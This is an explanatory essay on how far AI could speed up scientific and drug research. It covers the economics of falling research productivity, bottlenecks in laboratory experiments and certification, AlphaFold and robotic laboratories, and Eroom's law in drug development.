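Any study of research productivity needs some measure of ideas, as the OECD's review of this evidence points out. Total factor productivity is a poor one. It is the growth that remains after economists account for labour and capital, so it also reflects recessions, regulation and errors in price statistics. By this measure Italy was less productive in 2019 than in 2000, though its engineers surely had no less technical knowledge. Official statistics may also miss much of the value of new products, particularly free ones.

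Only an enormous measurement error could account for the whole decline, though. For research productivity to have stayed constant, growth would have had to rise 23-fold along with effort, to tens of percent a year. Two smaller errors could well be real. If true growth in recent decades was twice the official rate, research productivity fell by a factor of about 20 instead of 41. If researchers' average ability also halved, and the measure of effort missed it, the factor is about 10.

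The choice of benchmark matters more. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, asks why a given amount of research should be expected to produce constant percentage growth. One could just as well measure how much each researcher adds in absolute terms. In the growth equation with λ = 1, that amount is A^(1−β), which rises as technology improves if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1.

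Chips have a β of 0.2, and each researcher in 2014 added over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip as one in the early 1970s. The whole economy has a β of 3.1, and its research productivity fell even in absolute terms. Its technology became about 3.3 times as good between the 1930s and the early 21st century, so a 41-fold fall in percentage terms is a roughly 12-fold fall in absolute terms. Most of the crop results also show an absolute fall. The cancer figures were already in years of life, so the choice of benchmark does not affect them.

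The better benchmark depends on the question. An extra year of life is worth about the same to a patient however many years earlier research has added, so absolute gains are the better measure there. Forecasts of AI and economic growth usually concern percentage rates, so the original definition is the right one for them, even though it makes research productivity appear to fall in almost any maturing technology.

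Falling research productivity does not by itself mean stagnation. *Draft for comment*, a post on a forum about the study of progress, argues that many readers outside economics have misunderstood Bloom and colleagues on this point. Another post there, *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, explains that ideas get harder to find, but people also devote more effort to finding them and get better at it. Growth has sped up over the long run, which suggests that the added effort and skill have usually outweighed the rising difficulty, and the post treats the slowdown of the past 50 years as an exception.

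For centuries, growth accelerated because better technology supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Rich countries are now running out of this source of acceleration. In the United States, research effort could grow by 4.3% a year partly because a rising share of workers went into research, and that share can't rise forever. Birth rates have also fallen below the replacement level in most rich countries. If human effort stops growing, the formula for constant effort (with β = 3.1 and growth starting at 1.65% a year) implies that growth will halve in about 20 years and take nearly 40 more to halve again. The decline slows because slower growth uses up ideas more slowly. Without AI researchers or some other new source of effort, the economy would not keep growing at today's rate, so a forecaster who measures the speedup from automation against a constant 2% a year will understate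 it.

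## Why later discoveries take more work

Economists can measure the fall in research productivity without knowing its cause, but they need to know the cause to forecast how much automation will speed up research. Chemists might struggle to improve a drug because the best molecules are already on the market, in which case AI will struggle too. But AI may not struggle if the obstacle is that no human can learn enough chemistry in one lifetime.

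### Drawing from a fixed pool

The usual explanation is that people make the easiest discoveries first. Samuel Kortum turned this into a mathematical model, first in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994) and then in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). In the model, each new idea is a random draw from a fixed pool of possible techniques, and it counts as an invention only if it beats the best technique so far.

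If researchers have already tried n ideas, the next one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best yet. That chance is 1% after 99 ideas and 0.01% after 9,999. Each doubling of the number of ideas tried produces about 0.7 new bests on average, so a field has to keep doubling that number to get a steady flow of inventions. This would explain why the number of patents by American inventors hardly changed over three decades, even though American industry came to employ far more researchers.

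The size of each improvement depends on how rare very good ideas are. Kortum showed that steady percentage growth requires a Pareto distribution, in which ideas twice as good are always rarer by the same factor. If that factor is 2 to the power α, the best technique A improves with the number of ideas tried roughly as

$$A \propto n^{1/\alpha}$$

With α = 3, ideas twice as good are eight times as rare, and doubling the number of ideas tried makes the best technique about 26% better. Without crowding, α equals the difficulty exponent β, so the US economy's β of 3.1 means that ideas twice as good are nearly nine times as rare.

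In many other distributions, very good ideas are rarer still, and growth fades. In an exponential distribution, for example, going from 100 ideas to 200 improves the best one by about 13%, but going from 10,000 to 20,000 improves it by only 7%. Charles Jones showed in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021) that growth can continue even then if researchers combine existing ideas. Ten ingredients make about a thousand possible recipes, 20 make a million and 30 make a billion, so a few new ingredients add an enormous number of recipes to try. But this helps only if researchers can find the good ones.

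The fixed pool is a simplification that does not fit all the data. When Kortum chose values that matched the growth of research and productivity, the model predicted more researchers than there actually were. Other values gave the right number of researchers, but then industrial research explained only 10% to 20% of productivity growth.

New tools and new science can also refill the pool. Evenson and Kislev (1976) distinguished applied research, which searches a given pool, from basic research, which changes the pool. If α = 3 and a new instrument makes every idea in the pool twice as good, the chance of beating the old record rises eightfold, as if researchers had tried only an eighth as many ideas. Computer chips probably benefited from many such refills. In a fixed pool, their β of 0.2 would mean that ideas twice as good were only 15% rarer, which is hard to believe.

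AI can find ideas faster and choose better among them, but this also uses up the available ideas faster. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR compare an AI agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. Iyer reports in *Does AI speed up research?* that their model suggests agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Running the same agent again yields less than a second week's worth, because the first run has already found most of the improvements that agent can find. A more capable agent can find more, but eventually it runs out too.

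AI can help more by producing tools that put new discoveries within reach. Over 50 years, laboratories worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins. AlphaFold and its successors have predicted more than 200 million, and scientists now use these predictions as starting points for designing new proteins. Nobody knows how often AI will produce tools like this. A forecast based on past research productivity already includes the effect of earlier tools, such as the microscope and the computer.

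### The burden of knowledge

Even if equally good ideas never ran out, each generation of researchers would have more to learn before it could find new ones. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that people respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly. Specialists then need to work in teams, because none of them knows enough to finish an invention alone.

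He looked for these changes in US patents:

- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999.
- Between 1985 and 1999, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- The chance that a solo inventor would change technical field between one patent and the next averaged 54%, and fell by about 3 percentage points per decade.

These trends are harder to explain in other ways when taken together than when taken one at a time. Larger teams alone, for instance, might be the result of cheaper travel and email. But inventors also became more specialized even though they studied for longer. If there were no more to learn than before, longer study should have let them know about more fields. Patents that built on more earlier patents also had larger teams, with an average of 2.9 inventors for drugs and 1.4 for amusement devices.

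The evidence on age is weaker than the rest. Jones matched inventors' names and postcodes to a public website and found birth dates for about 56,000 of them, most of whom had not yet assigned their patents to a company. But the trend is similar among Nobel prizewinners, whose age at the time of the winning work has risen by 5.8 years per century. Jones concludes in *Age and Great Invention* (2010) that innovators are productive for a shrinking part of their lives.

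*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) analysed millions of papers and patents and found that the further established researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. This penalty has grown over the past five decades. Part of it could arise because people change fields when their old work is going badly. However, the penalty also applied to scientists who moved to COVID-19 research during the pandemic, who had an obvious other reason to move.

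AI could avoid much of the burden of knowledge. Jones thought better teaching might offset this burden, but that the speed of human learning probably has physiological limits. New copies of an AI model don't have to learn what the model already knows, and a copy can switch from battery research to protein research overnight.

Some evidence suggests that this already helps. The unreleased OpenAI model that wrote 722 mathematics manuscripts worked on far more kinds of problem than any one mathematician could. In biology, OpenAI had thousands of agents examine the effects of switching off different genes in mouse brains and search the literature for explanations. By the company's own estimate, people would have needed months to a year for the same analysis. The explanations still need testing in a laboratory.

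These cases show that AI can learn many subjects with little effort. It is less clear that wide reading leads to better questions. Iyer argues that linking ideas from different fields has not yet helped AI solve ambiguous problems. Papers also leave out much of what experimenters know, such as how a cell culture looks just before it dies. As long as people have to check AI's work, they will need the education to understand it.

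### Safe projects

Some of the difficulty may come from how societies organise research. Suppose a scientist on a three-year contract can choose between two projects. A safe one has an 80% chance of a result worth 1 unit to the field, and a bold one has a 5% chance of a result worth 50. The bold project is worth about three times as much on average, but 19 times out of 20 it leaves the scientist with nothing to show an employer. If most scientists choose the safe project, a field can slow down even though many good ideas remain to be found.

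AI could weaken this incentive by making each failure matter less. A scientist who could try 32 bold projects in three years would have an 81% chance that at least one succeeded. But the same tools could also produce dozens of safe papers, and a scientist whose employer counts papers will probably write those instead. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study in which AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

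### The dispute over disruptiveness

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the mid-20th century. They counted a paper as disruptive if later researchers cited it without also citing the work it was based on. Their measure, the CD index, is

$$CD = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

where N_F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, N_B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and N_R the number that cite only its references. If these numbers are 8, 2 and 10, the score is 6/20, or 0.3. The highest possible score is 1.

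A paper with no references automatically gets a disruptiveness score of 1 if anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that this produced the downward trend in disruptiveness. A bug in plotting software had hidden almost a million papers with a score of 1 from one of the original charts, though not from the analysis. When Holst and colleagues removed those papers, the decline almost disappeared for scientific papers and became much smaller for patents.

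In samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that the databases listed with no references, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents actually had some. As the databases became more complete, fewer papers mistakenly received a perfect disruptiveness score, so the average seemed to fall.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that their critics' own data were flawed. The critics had checked papers in a different database, and about 20% of the items they had analysed were not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked, 48 were also in the original database, which listed the references correctly for 45 of them.

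Park and colleagues then analyzed the critics' data, leaving out every paper without references, and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Percentiles can exaggerate small changes when most scores are close together. But the score itself fell by 0.08 in their original data, even with the critics' proposed adjustment for missing references. That is nearly the difference between an average paper (0.04) and a Nobel-winning one (0.13).

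The reply convincingly disputes the quality of the critics' data, and even the critics' analysis still shows some decline in patents. Some decline is therefore probably real, though its size in science is uncertain. The cause is also unclear, because depleted pools, narrow specialists and cautious funders could all make papers less disruptive. Park and colleagues cite studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields, such as AI and fetal surgery, as expected if new fields refill the pool.

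### Too many papers to read

A large field can also slow down because nobody can keep up with it. Someone who reads 200 papers a year can read 10% of a field that publishes 2,000, but only 0.4% of one that publishes 50,000. Johan Chu and James Evans argue in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021) that overwhelmed readers fall back on already well-known papers, which makes it harder for new ideas to get enough attention to spread.

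"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" tested the effect of field size using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers each year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous. The list of most-cited papers changed less, and new papers were less likely ever to join it. New papers also became less disruptive, but only that result relies on a measure like the disputed one. A more serious problem is that fields usually grow as they age, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from depletion.

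AI could help by reading everything and pointing out unusual work that people would miss, but it also makes papers much easier to write. Iyer describes a theory by Carl Bergstrom and Kevin Gross in which extra submissions exhaust reviewers and make their judgements less accurate. Researchers with weak papers then have a better chance of acceptance, so they submit even more. Faster reviewing would not stop this if submissions grew even faster.

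### How much of the difficulty would remain

Forecasters usually estimate β from the history of human research, which combines all these causes. Benjamin Jones points out that the burden of knowledge affects growth in the same way as a shrinking supply of ideas, so forecasters cannot separate the two using growth figures alone.

His patent data allow a very rough guess. If teams grew only because each member knew less, the rise in team size would reduce inventions per inventor by about 1.2% a year. At the measured rate, a career that once ran from 29 to 65 would lose 6.6 years in a century, which would cut output by another 0.2% a year. Together these effects make up a little over a quarter of the 5.1% yearly fall in research productivity in the whole US economy. This share could be too low, because it leaves out the ideas that narrow specialists never have, or too high, because some teams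 grew for other reasons.

If AI removed that quarter and nothing else changed, β would fall from 3.1 to about 2.2. A one-off tenfold rise in research effort would then make technology about 2.8 times as good before growth returned to its old rate, compared with 2.1 times at the historical β. Most of the difficulty would remain, because the ideas themselves would still be hard to find in nature. The gain could also be smaller if AI adds papers to journals faster than it helps people find the good ones.

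## Laboratory experiments and engineering tests

An AI system that has read every paper about enzymes still can't be sure that a new enzyme will work until someone makes it and measures it. Most laboratory research repeats the same cycle. Researchers design something, make it, test it, and learn from the result before they design the next version. For a team that wants an enzyme to survive higher temperatures, one round might look like this (the times are rough and vary a lot between laboratories):

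| Step | Days | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which variants to try | 3 | Faster thinking |
| Order the DNA and wait for delivery | 10 | Neither |
| Put the DNA into bacteria and grow them | 3 | Neither |
| Extract and purify the enzyme | 2 | Robots |
| Measure how well it works | 1 | Robots |
| Analyse the results | 2 | Faster thinking |

If AI did the thinking instantly, the round would take 16 days instead of 21. If robots also did their part instantly, it would take 13 days, a speedup of 1.6 times. The longest remaining delay would be waiting for the DNA to be delivered. A laboratory that made its own DNA in two days would finish the round in five days, including three for the bacteria to grow.

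*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes a real project of this kind. A robotic system took six months to improve a protein, including shipping delays, compared with 6 to 12 months by hand. Its developers thought better planning could cut the system's time to two months, and continuous operation could cut it to one or two weeks.

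Biological growth is harder to speed up. Some bacteria double in 20 minutes, but human cells take about a day and a mouse pregnancy takes three weeks. Chemists have more freedom because they can sometimes change the process itself. The developers of one materials laboratory replaced a baking step of two to six hours with one of 10 minutes.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also estimate how much AI could speed up a whole biomedical project. Their hypothetical project takes 36 months: 24 of thinking and paperwork, nine of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and three of biological waiting that nobody can shorten. If the thinking and paperwork go 100 times faster and the laboratory work goes 25 times faster, the project takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months, a speedup of 10. Biological waiting then takes up 83% of the project, compared with 8% before. If the project instead had six months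 of laboratory work and six of biological waiting, the speedup would be only 5.6.

The factors of 100 for designing experiments and 25 for carrying them out come from reports about particular tasks, often under favourable conditions. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about both factors. All seven who answered about design thought 100 was too high, and seven of the eight thought 25 was too high.

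Researchers can get around slow experiments by predicting results instead of measuring them, choosing experiments so well that they need fewer, or building robotic laboratories that run many at once.

### Prediction: what AlphaFold changed

To find a protein's shape, researchers usually grow it into crystals, fire X-rays at them and work backwards from the resulting pattern. According to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), this can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more per protein. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the protein's sequence of amino acids, which is cheap to read from DNA. In a blind test in 2020, it scored nearly 90 out of 100 on average, close to the score the organisers considered equal to an experimental result. Until 2016, the winners of these tests had rarely scored above 40.

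Hill and Stein found that after DeepMind released the first predictions in July 2021, experimenters solved new structures at about the same rate as before until early 2024, and published them in leading journals about as often. Experimenters were also starting new work rather than just finishing old projects, since over 60% of the latest structures came from data they had collected after the release.

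Part of the reason may be that people like to keep doing the work they are good at. But the predictions are also sometimes wrong or incomplete. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which AlphaFold misplaced about 10% of the amino acids whose positions it had predicted with the highest confidence. It also usually predicts a protein's default shape, whereas a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when a particular molecule is attached.

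AlphaFold did change one step of the experiment, interpreting the X-ray pattern. This step is much easier if the researcher can start from a similar shape, which an AlphaFold prediction can now provide. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions were the starting shape for over half of the X-ray structures that used one and had no close relative in the database. Researchers still had to grow the crystals and collect the data.

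AlphaFold had a larger effect on biologists who use protein shapes but don't measure them. Hill and Stein compared proteins whose shapes were already known with proteins whose shapes AlphaFold revealed for the first time. Research on the second group rose by 16% to 25% relative to the first, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. This doesn't show that total research increased. If biologists had been writing 100 papers about the first group and 20 about the second, a relative rise of 25% could mean five extra papers about the second group, or the same 120 papers with four moved from the first group to the second. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also find that research changed direction, as a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2 came out.

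The effect had not reached drug discovery by 2024. Hill and Stein found no increase in early laboratory tests of possible drugs against the newly revealed proteins, although the estimate is imprecise and companies keep much of this work secret. They think the likely reason is that nobody wants to test drugs against a protein before knowing what it does and whether it matters in a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals to find out. *AI and science are colliding* (Innovation Growth Lab, 2025), a study of 5 million publications, patents and protein structures, reports that AlphaFold 2 had only a moderate and mixed effect on patents and clinical research.

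Few fields could copy AlphaFold's success quickly, because predictive models have to be trained on measurements. Duraisamy guesses that the data behind AlphaFold took about 100,000 years of doctoral students' work, and points out that AI weather forecasts depend on more than 50 years of work on simulations and sensors.

### Choosing the next experiment

Software can reduce the number of experiments needed by using each result to decide what to try next. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected tests of this in materials science and chemistry. The median reduction was sixfold, for example from 60 experiments to 10, and results ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold.

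Most of these tests compared the software with random choice or a fixed grid of experiments, which a good chemist should beat. In a test to find the best temperature for making a material, the software needed 10 experiments and human experts needed 13 or 14. In a harder test with ten variables, 50 chemists got 15% higher yields than the software in the first five experiments. The software had overtaken them by the fifteenth, and within 50 experiments it had found the best recipe, which none of the chemists found.

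The advantage over random choice also shrinks in a long search. After n random experiments, there is an even chance that the best one so far lies in the top

$$1 - 0.5^{1/n}$$

of all possible results. That is the top 7% after 10 experiments and the top 0.7% after 100, which leaves little room for improvement. Adesiji and colleagues find that the software's lead usually peaks at 10 to 20 experiments for each variable that researchers can adjust.

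Choosing experiments one at a time can lengthen a project even if it reduces the number of experiments, because the software can't choose the next one until it has the last result. If each experiment takes a week, 10 well-chosen ones take 10 weeks, while a laboratory with enough equipment could run 60 random ones at the same time and finish in one week.

### Robotic laboratories

Self-driving laboratories combine software that chooses experiments with robots that carry them out, usually in batches. Their reported speedups are mostly gains in throughput. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that did 688 experiments in eight days. Doing them by hand, at half a day each, would have taken 344 days, about 43 times as long. But the system handled 16 samples at a time, so each batch took about four and a half hours, and a chemist waiting for a single result would not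 have got it much sooner than by hand.

The best-known example also gives reason to doubt that faster prediction leads to useful materials. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri later examined the predictions and found little evidence of materials that were new, plausible and useful.

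On the same day as the GNoME announcement, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that their A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. People built the laboratory and chose the targets from computed predictions, some of them DeepMind's. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from X-ray patterns.

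Other chemists doubted both the identifications and the claim of novelty. A pattern that seems to come from a new compound may come from a mixture of two others, as Northwestern University's magazine Helix explains. In an *Author Correction* in January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues reported that they had rechecked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 compounds. Four were inconclusive, and they removed another because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They also said that "novel" had meant new to the software, not necessarily new to science. A-Lab still made about two confirmed compounds a day, but the correction came out more than two years after the paper.

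More recent laboratories have kept people involved in the work. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a search for a catalyst that helps turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. Robots made metal powders and tested 30 catalysts in two hours, while human chemists added their knowledge to the software's model. The team found a record-breaking catalyst in five weeks and estimated that conventional work would have taken 60 weeks. The twelvefold speedup depends on that estimate, and it covers finding the catalyst but not building a factory that uses it.

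In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026), OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design experiments, interpret the data and decide what to try next, while robots did the laboratory work. The aim was to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months with minimal human intervention. According to SynBioBeta, the ingredients for a gram of a standard test protein now cost $422, down from a previous best of $698.

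OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), reports a real improvement in cost rather than speed, and it does not show how long people with the same robots would have taken. It argues that much of life science has too few rounds of trial and learning. Cell-free protein synthesis suited a robotic laboratory unusually well because nobody had to wait for cells to grow, and the test protein glows, which makes it easy to measure.

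### Robin and Co-Scientist

Two AI systems described in Nature in May 2026 did the reasoning, while people did the laboratory work. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) describes how Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, planned experiments, proposed follow-up work and drew conclusions from the data. For dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin suggested helping cells in the retina to clear away debris. It then picked candidate drugs, which people tested on cells. One of them, ripasudil, is already used for another eye disease and worked in the cell tests, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*.

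Blekhman accepts that Robin and Google's Co-Scientist did in hours what would normally take weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. That speedup does not include the experiments or any tests in patients. A reader of his essay pointed out that, before starting, the laboratory also replaced the fresh eye material in Robin's plan with beads and a standard cell line, because they were easier and quicker to get. The same reader suggested that laboratories always test two or three low-ranked ideas along with the top-ranked ones. If the low-ranked ideas work just as often, the AI's ranking is not helping.

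Co-Scientist also proposes hypotheses and experiments. In its most famous demonstration, it took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after about ten years, but unlike Co-Scientist's two days, that time included the experiments that showed it was right. Nature Asia reports that the developers of both systems intend a scientist to always be involved.

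### Testing aircraft and building factories

For decades, engineers have used simulations in place of physical measurements, for example to predict how cars will crash and how wings will perform in flight. They still build prototypes, because a simulation includes only the kinds of failure its developers thought to model.

Some tests are slow because they have to imitate years of use. Repeated bending can crack metal that would survive a single bend. Suppose an airliner is designed to last 40,000 flights and its makers want to test it for 80,000. If a machine puts the airframe through a simulated flight every ten minutes, day and night, the test takes about a year and a half. Bending it harder would save time, but could cause cracks that would never appear in normal use. Certification adds paperwork, reviews and flight tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration says a new type of aircraft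 takes five to nine years to certify.

Computer chips have a similar latency problem. An advanced chip takes three months or more to make, in over a thousand steps. The factory can process thousands of silicon wafers at once, but a designer who finds a mistake in the finished chip has to wait months for the next version. Exyte, a company that builds chip factories, estimates that a new one takes an average of about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Physical processes such as the setting of concrete take the same time in both places, so much of the American delay must come from permits, labour and organisation.

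Duraisamy's speedup of 1.4 for aviation depends on his guess that AI can remove 30% of the obstacles. A moderate error in this guess would not change the result much. The speedup would be 1.25 if AI removed 20% of the obstacles and 2 if it removed 50%.

His assumption that the other 70% would stay the same is more doubtful. Testing takes a long time partly because engineers have to change the design and test it again when they find faults. If better designs prevented enough faults to shorten the 70% by a third, the speedup would be 2.1.

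The steps also overlap. American rules allow airlines to fly a new type of aircraft before its fatigue test is complete, as long as no aircraft has made more than half as many flights as the test has simulated. A faster fatigue test might therefore not bring the first passenger flight forward.

Duraisamy's list of obstacles also includes retraining pilots and replacing fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. These delay when most passengers fly in better aircraft, but not when the first one is ready. If they made up 20 of the 70 percentage points, leaving them out would raise the speedup from 1.4 to 1.6 for the first aircraft. All these changes to his assumptions still give figures far below 10, so he is probably right to rule out a tenfold speedup for commercial aviation.

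### Waiting for institutions

Other delays come from rules and queues. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite studies in which ethics approval took between 50 and 138 days on average and peer review took 17 weeks. Nearly all of the review time was waiting, since each reviewer spent only about six hours on a round. Blekhman adds that university lawyers may spend months negotiating data-sharing agreements and that visa problems can delay hiring by months or years, though he gives no measurements for either.

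Institutions could choose to shorten many of these waits. During the pandemic in 2020, a private programme called Fast Grants promised scientists a funding decision within 48 hours, while an ordinary grant can take a year or more. Blekhman gives the example of Capable, a company that says it can go from designing a drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It has its own animal facility, keeps vets on standby and gets its experimental protocols approved in advance. AI for designing drugs is only one of the six parts of its system.

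Some of the delay serves a purpose, because ethics committees protect patients. Capable still got approval, but did so before the project began. This works for a company that repeats similar experiments, but less well for a university group that tries something different each time.

Institutions also change slowly. Blekhman compares AI with office computers, which raised productivity only after more than a decade, once companies had reorganised their work around them. Hebenstreit and colleagues questioned eight researchers. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to limit the speedup at least moderately, and six called it a major or crucial limit.

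In the 36-month project, the tenfold speedup assumes that AI makes ethics approval and peer review 100 times faster too, because the model includes them under thinking. If approval still took three months and peer review four, the project would take 10.5 months, a speedup of 3.4. But peer review need not delay the next project, because researchers can post their results online and carry on. If the project ends when the results are posted, it shrinks from 32 months to 6.5, a speedup of 4.9. Ethics approval has to come before the experiment, so any delay in it delays everything that follows.

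## Drug development: faster discovery, slow trials

A new drug faces most of these laboratory delays and then years of tests in people. The work usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists look for compounds that act on the target, improve the best ones and check their safety in cells and animals. In Phase I trials, researchers look for a safe dose in a few dozen people. In Phase II, they look for signs that the drug works, usually in a few hundred patients, and in Phase III they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. Finally, a regulator reviews the results.

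Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to Improve R&D Productivity*, estimated what each stage takes, mostly from the records of large drug companies.

| Stage | Years | Cost per candidate (million dollars) | Chance of passing | Candidates needed per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find compounds that act on the target | 1 | 1 | 80% | 24 |
| Pick the most promising | 1.5 | 2.5 | 75% | 19 |
| Improve them | 2 | 10 | 85% | 15 |
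| Test safety in cells and animals | 1 | 5 | 69% | 12 |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 15 | 54% | 8.6 |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 40 | 34% | 4.6 |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 150 | 70% | 1.6 |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 40 | 91% | 1.1 |

Developing a drug takes 13.5 years, eight of them after trials in people begin. For each approval, a company must start about 24 projects and spend about $870 million, roughly 70% of it on projects that fail. Cost estimates vary widely. *D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine* gives a range of $161 million to $4.54 billion for a full programme of clinical trials.

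More recent figures look worse. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that from 2011 to 2020, successful drugs spent an average of 10.5 years in trials and review: 2.3 in Phase I, 3.6 in Phase II, 3.3 in Phase III and 1.3 in review. The American biotechnology association BIO (2021) put the chance of approval for a drug entering Phase I in that decade at 7.9%. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* reports a chance of 6.7% for 2014 to 2023.

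AI companies mostly claim to save time before the first trial. In July 2026 the Lithuanian news outlet Lrytas cited a Reuters report that drugs traditionally take about six years to reach trials. Iambic, a company that combines AI with automated laboratories, says it can sometimes reach them in under two. If trials and review then take eight years, cutting the first stage from six years to two shortens the total from 14 years to 10, a speedup of 1.4 times. Even if discovery were instant, the speedup would be only 1.75 times.

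Cost savings are similarly limited. In Paul and colleagues' figures, everything before Phase I accounts for about a third of the $870 million. If AI made this early work free, the same budget would produce about 1.5 times as many drugs.

### Eroom's law

The drug industry's discovery tools have already improved hugely. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that by the end of the 1990s, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster from the 1970s on, and the labour needed to work out a protein's structure from X-ray patterns fell more than a thousandfold over 50 years. Testing a library of compounds against a target became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s.

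Over the same decades, companies got fewer and fewer drugs for their money. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. This number halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a total fall of roughly a hundredfold. They called the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. By 2010 the industry was spending an average of $2.17 billion on research for each new drug, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*.

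In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell argues that companies still have plenty of chemistry to explore, since the number of possible compounds is practically infinite and many targets remain unused. He puts more weight on competition from old drugs as a cause of the decline. Once a patent expires, the drug's price often falls to about a tenth, and the drug works as well as ever. These cheap copies have grown from a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% now. A company with a new blood pressure pill has to show that it beats very good pills that cost almost nothing, so it looks instead for a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, where researchers have had far less success.

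The 2012 paper also attributed the decline in efficiency to more cautious regulators, overspending in profitable years and too much faith in screening huge numbers of compounds. Some of the lost efficiency was worth giving up, because it came from doctors in the 1950s and 1960s being free to try out drugs on patients in ways that would horrify people today.

Drug approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010. The FDA used to approve 20 to 30 new drugs a year and now approves about twice as many, but companies also spend more, so approvals per dollar have risen only modestly. Part of the rise comes from drugs for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. Researchers can often find good laboratory models for these diseases, but each drug helps fewer patients.

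As with computers and telescopes, nobody knows how the field would have done without the new tools. Eroom's law also measures drugs per dollar rather than the time per drug, and counts a slightly improved cancer drug the same as a vaccine that ends a pandemic. But Eroom's law is still a good reason to doubt that cheaper discovery will automatically bring more medicines. If free discovery would have raised output only 1.5-fold, rising costs and failures in the rest of the process could easily cancel the gain.

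### One better test or ten times as many candidates

Scannell and Bosley suggest another reason why such large improvements achieved so little. Companies became much better at testing many candidates but may have become worse at predicting which would work in patients.

Their model gives every candidate two scores, one for how well it does in a laboratory test and one for how well it would do in patients. Both follow a bell curve, and a correlation ρ (rho) describes how closely they match. At ρ = 0 the test tells the company nothing, and at ρ = 1 it ranks the candidates perfectly. A candidate moves on if its test score passes a threshold, and it is a good drug if its score in patients passes another. The chance that a chosen candidate is good is then

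$$\frac{P(\text{passes the test and is good})}{P(\text{passes the test})}$$

Testing more candidates lets the company set a stricter threshold. If it can afford to take only one candidate into trials, testing 10,000 instead of 1,000 lets it pick the top one in 10,000 rather than the top one in 1,000. The table shows the model's results if one candidate in 100 would work in patients.

| Correlation between test and patients | Chance that a chosen candidate works, top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
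|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 91% |

A company using a test with a correlation of 0.4 can raise its chance of success from 14% to 21% by testing ten times as many candidates. Improving the correlation to 0.5 without testing more candidates does slightly better, raising the chance to 23%. With a correlation of 0.2, testing ten times as many candidates hardly helps, because it finds candidates that score higher on the test but aren't much better as drugs.

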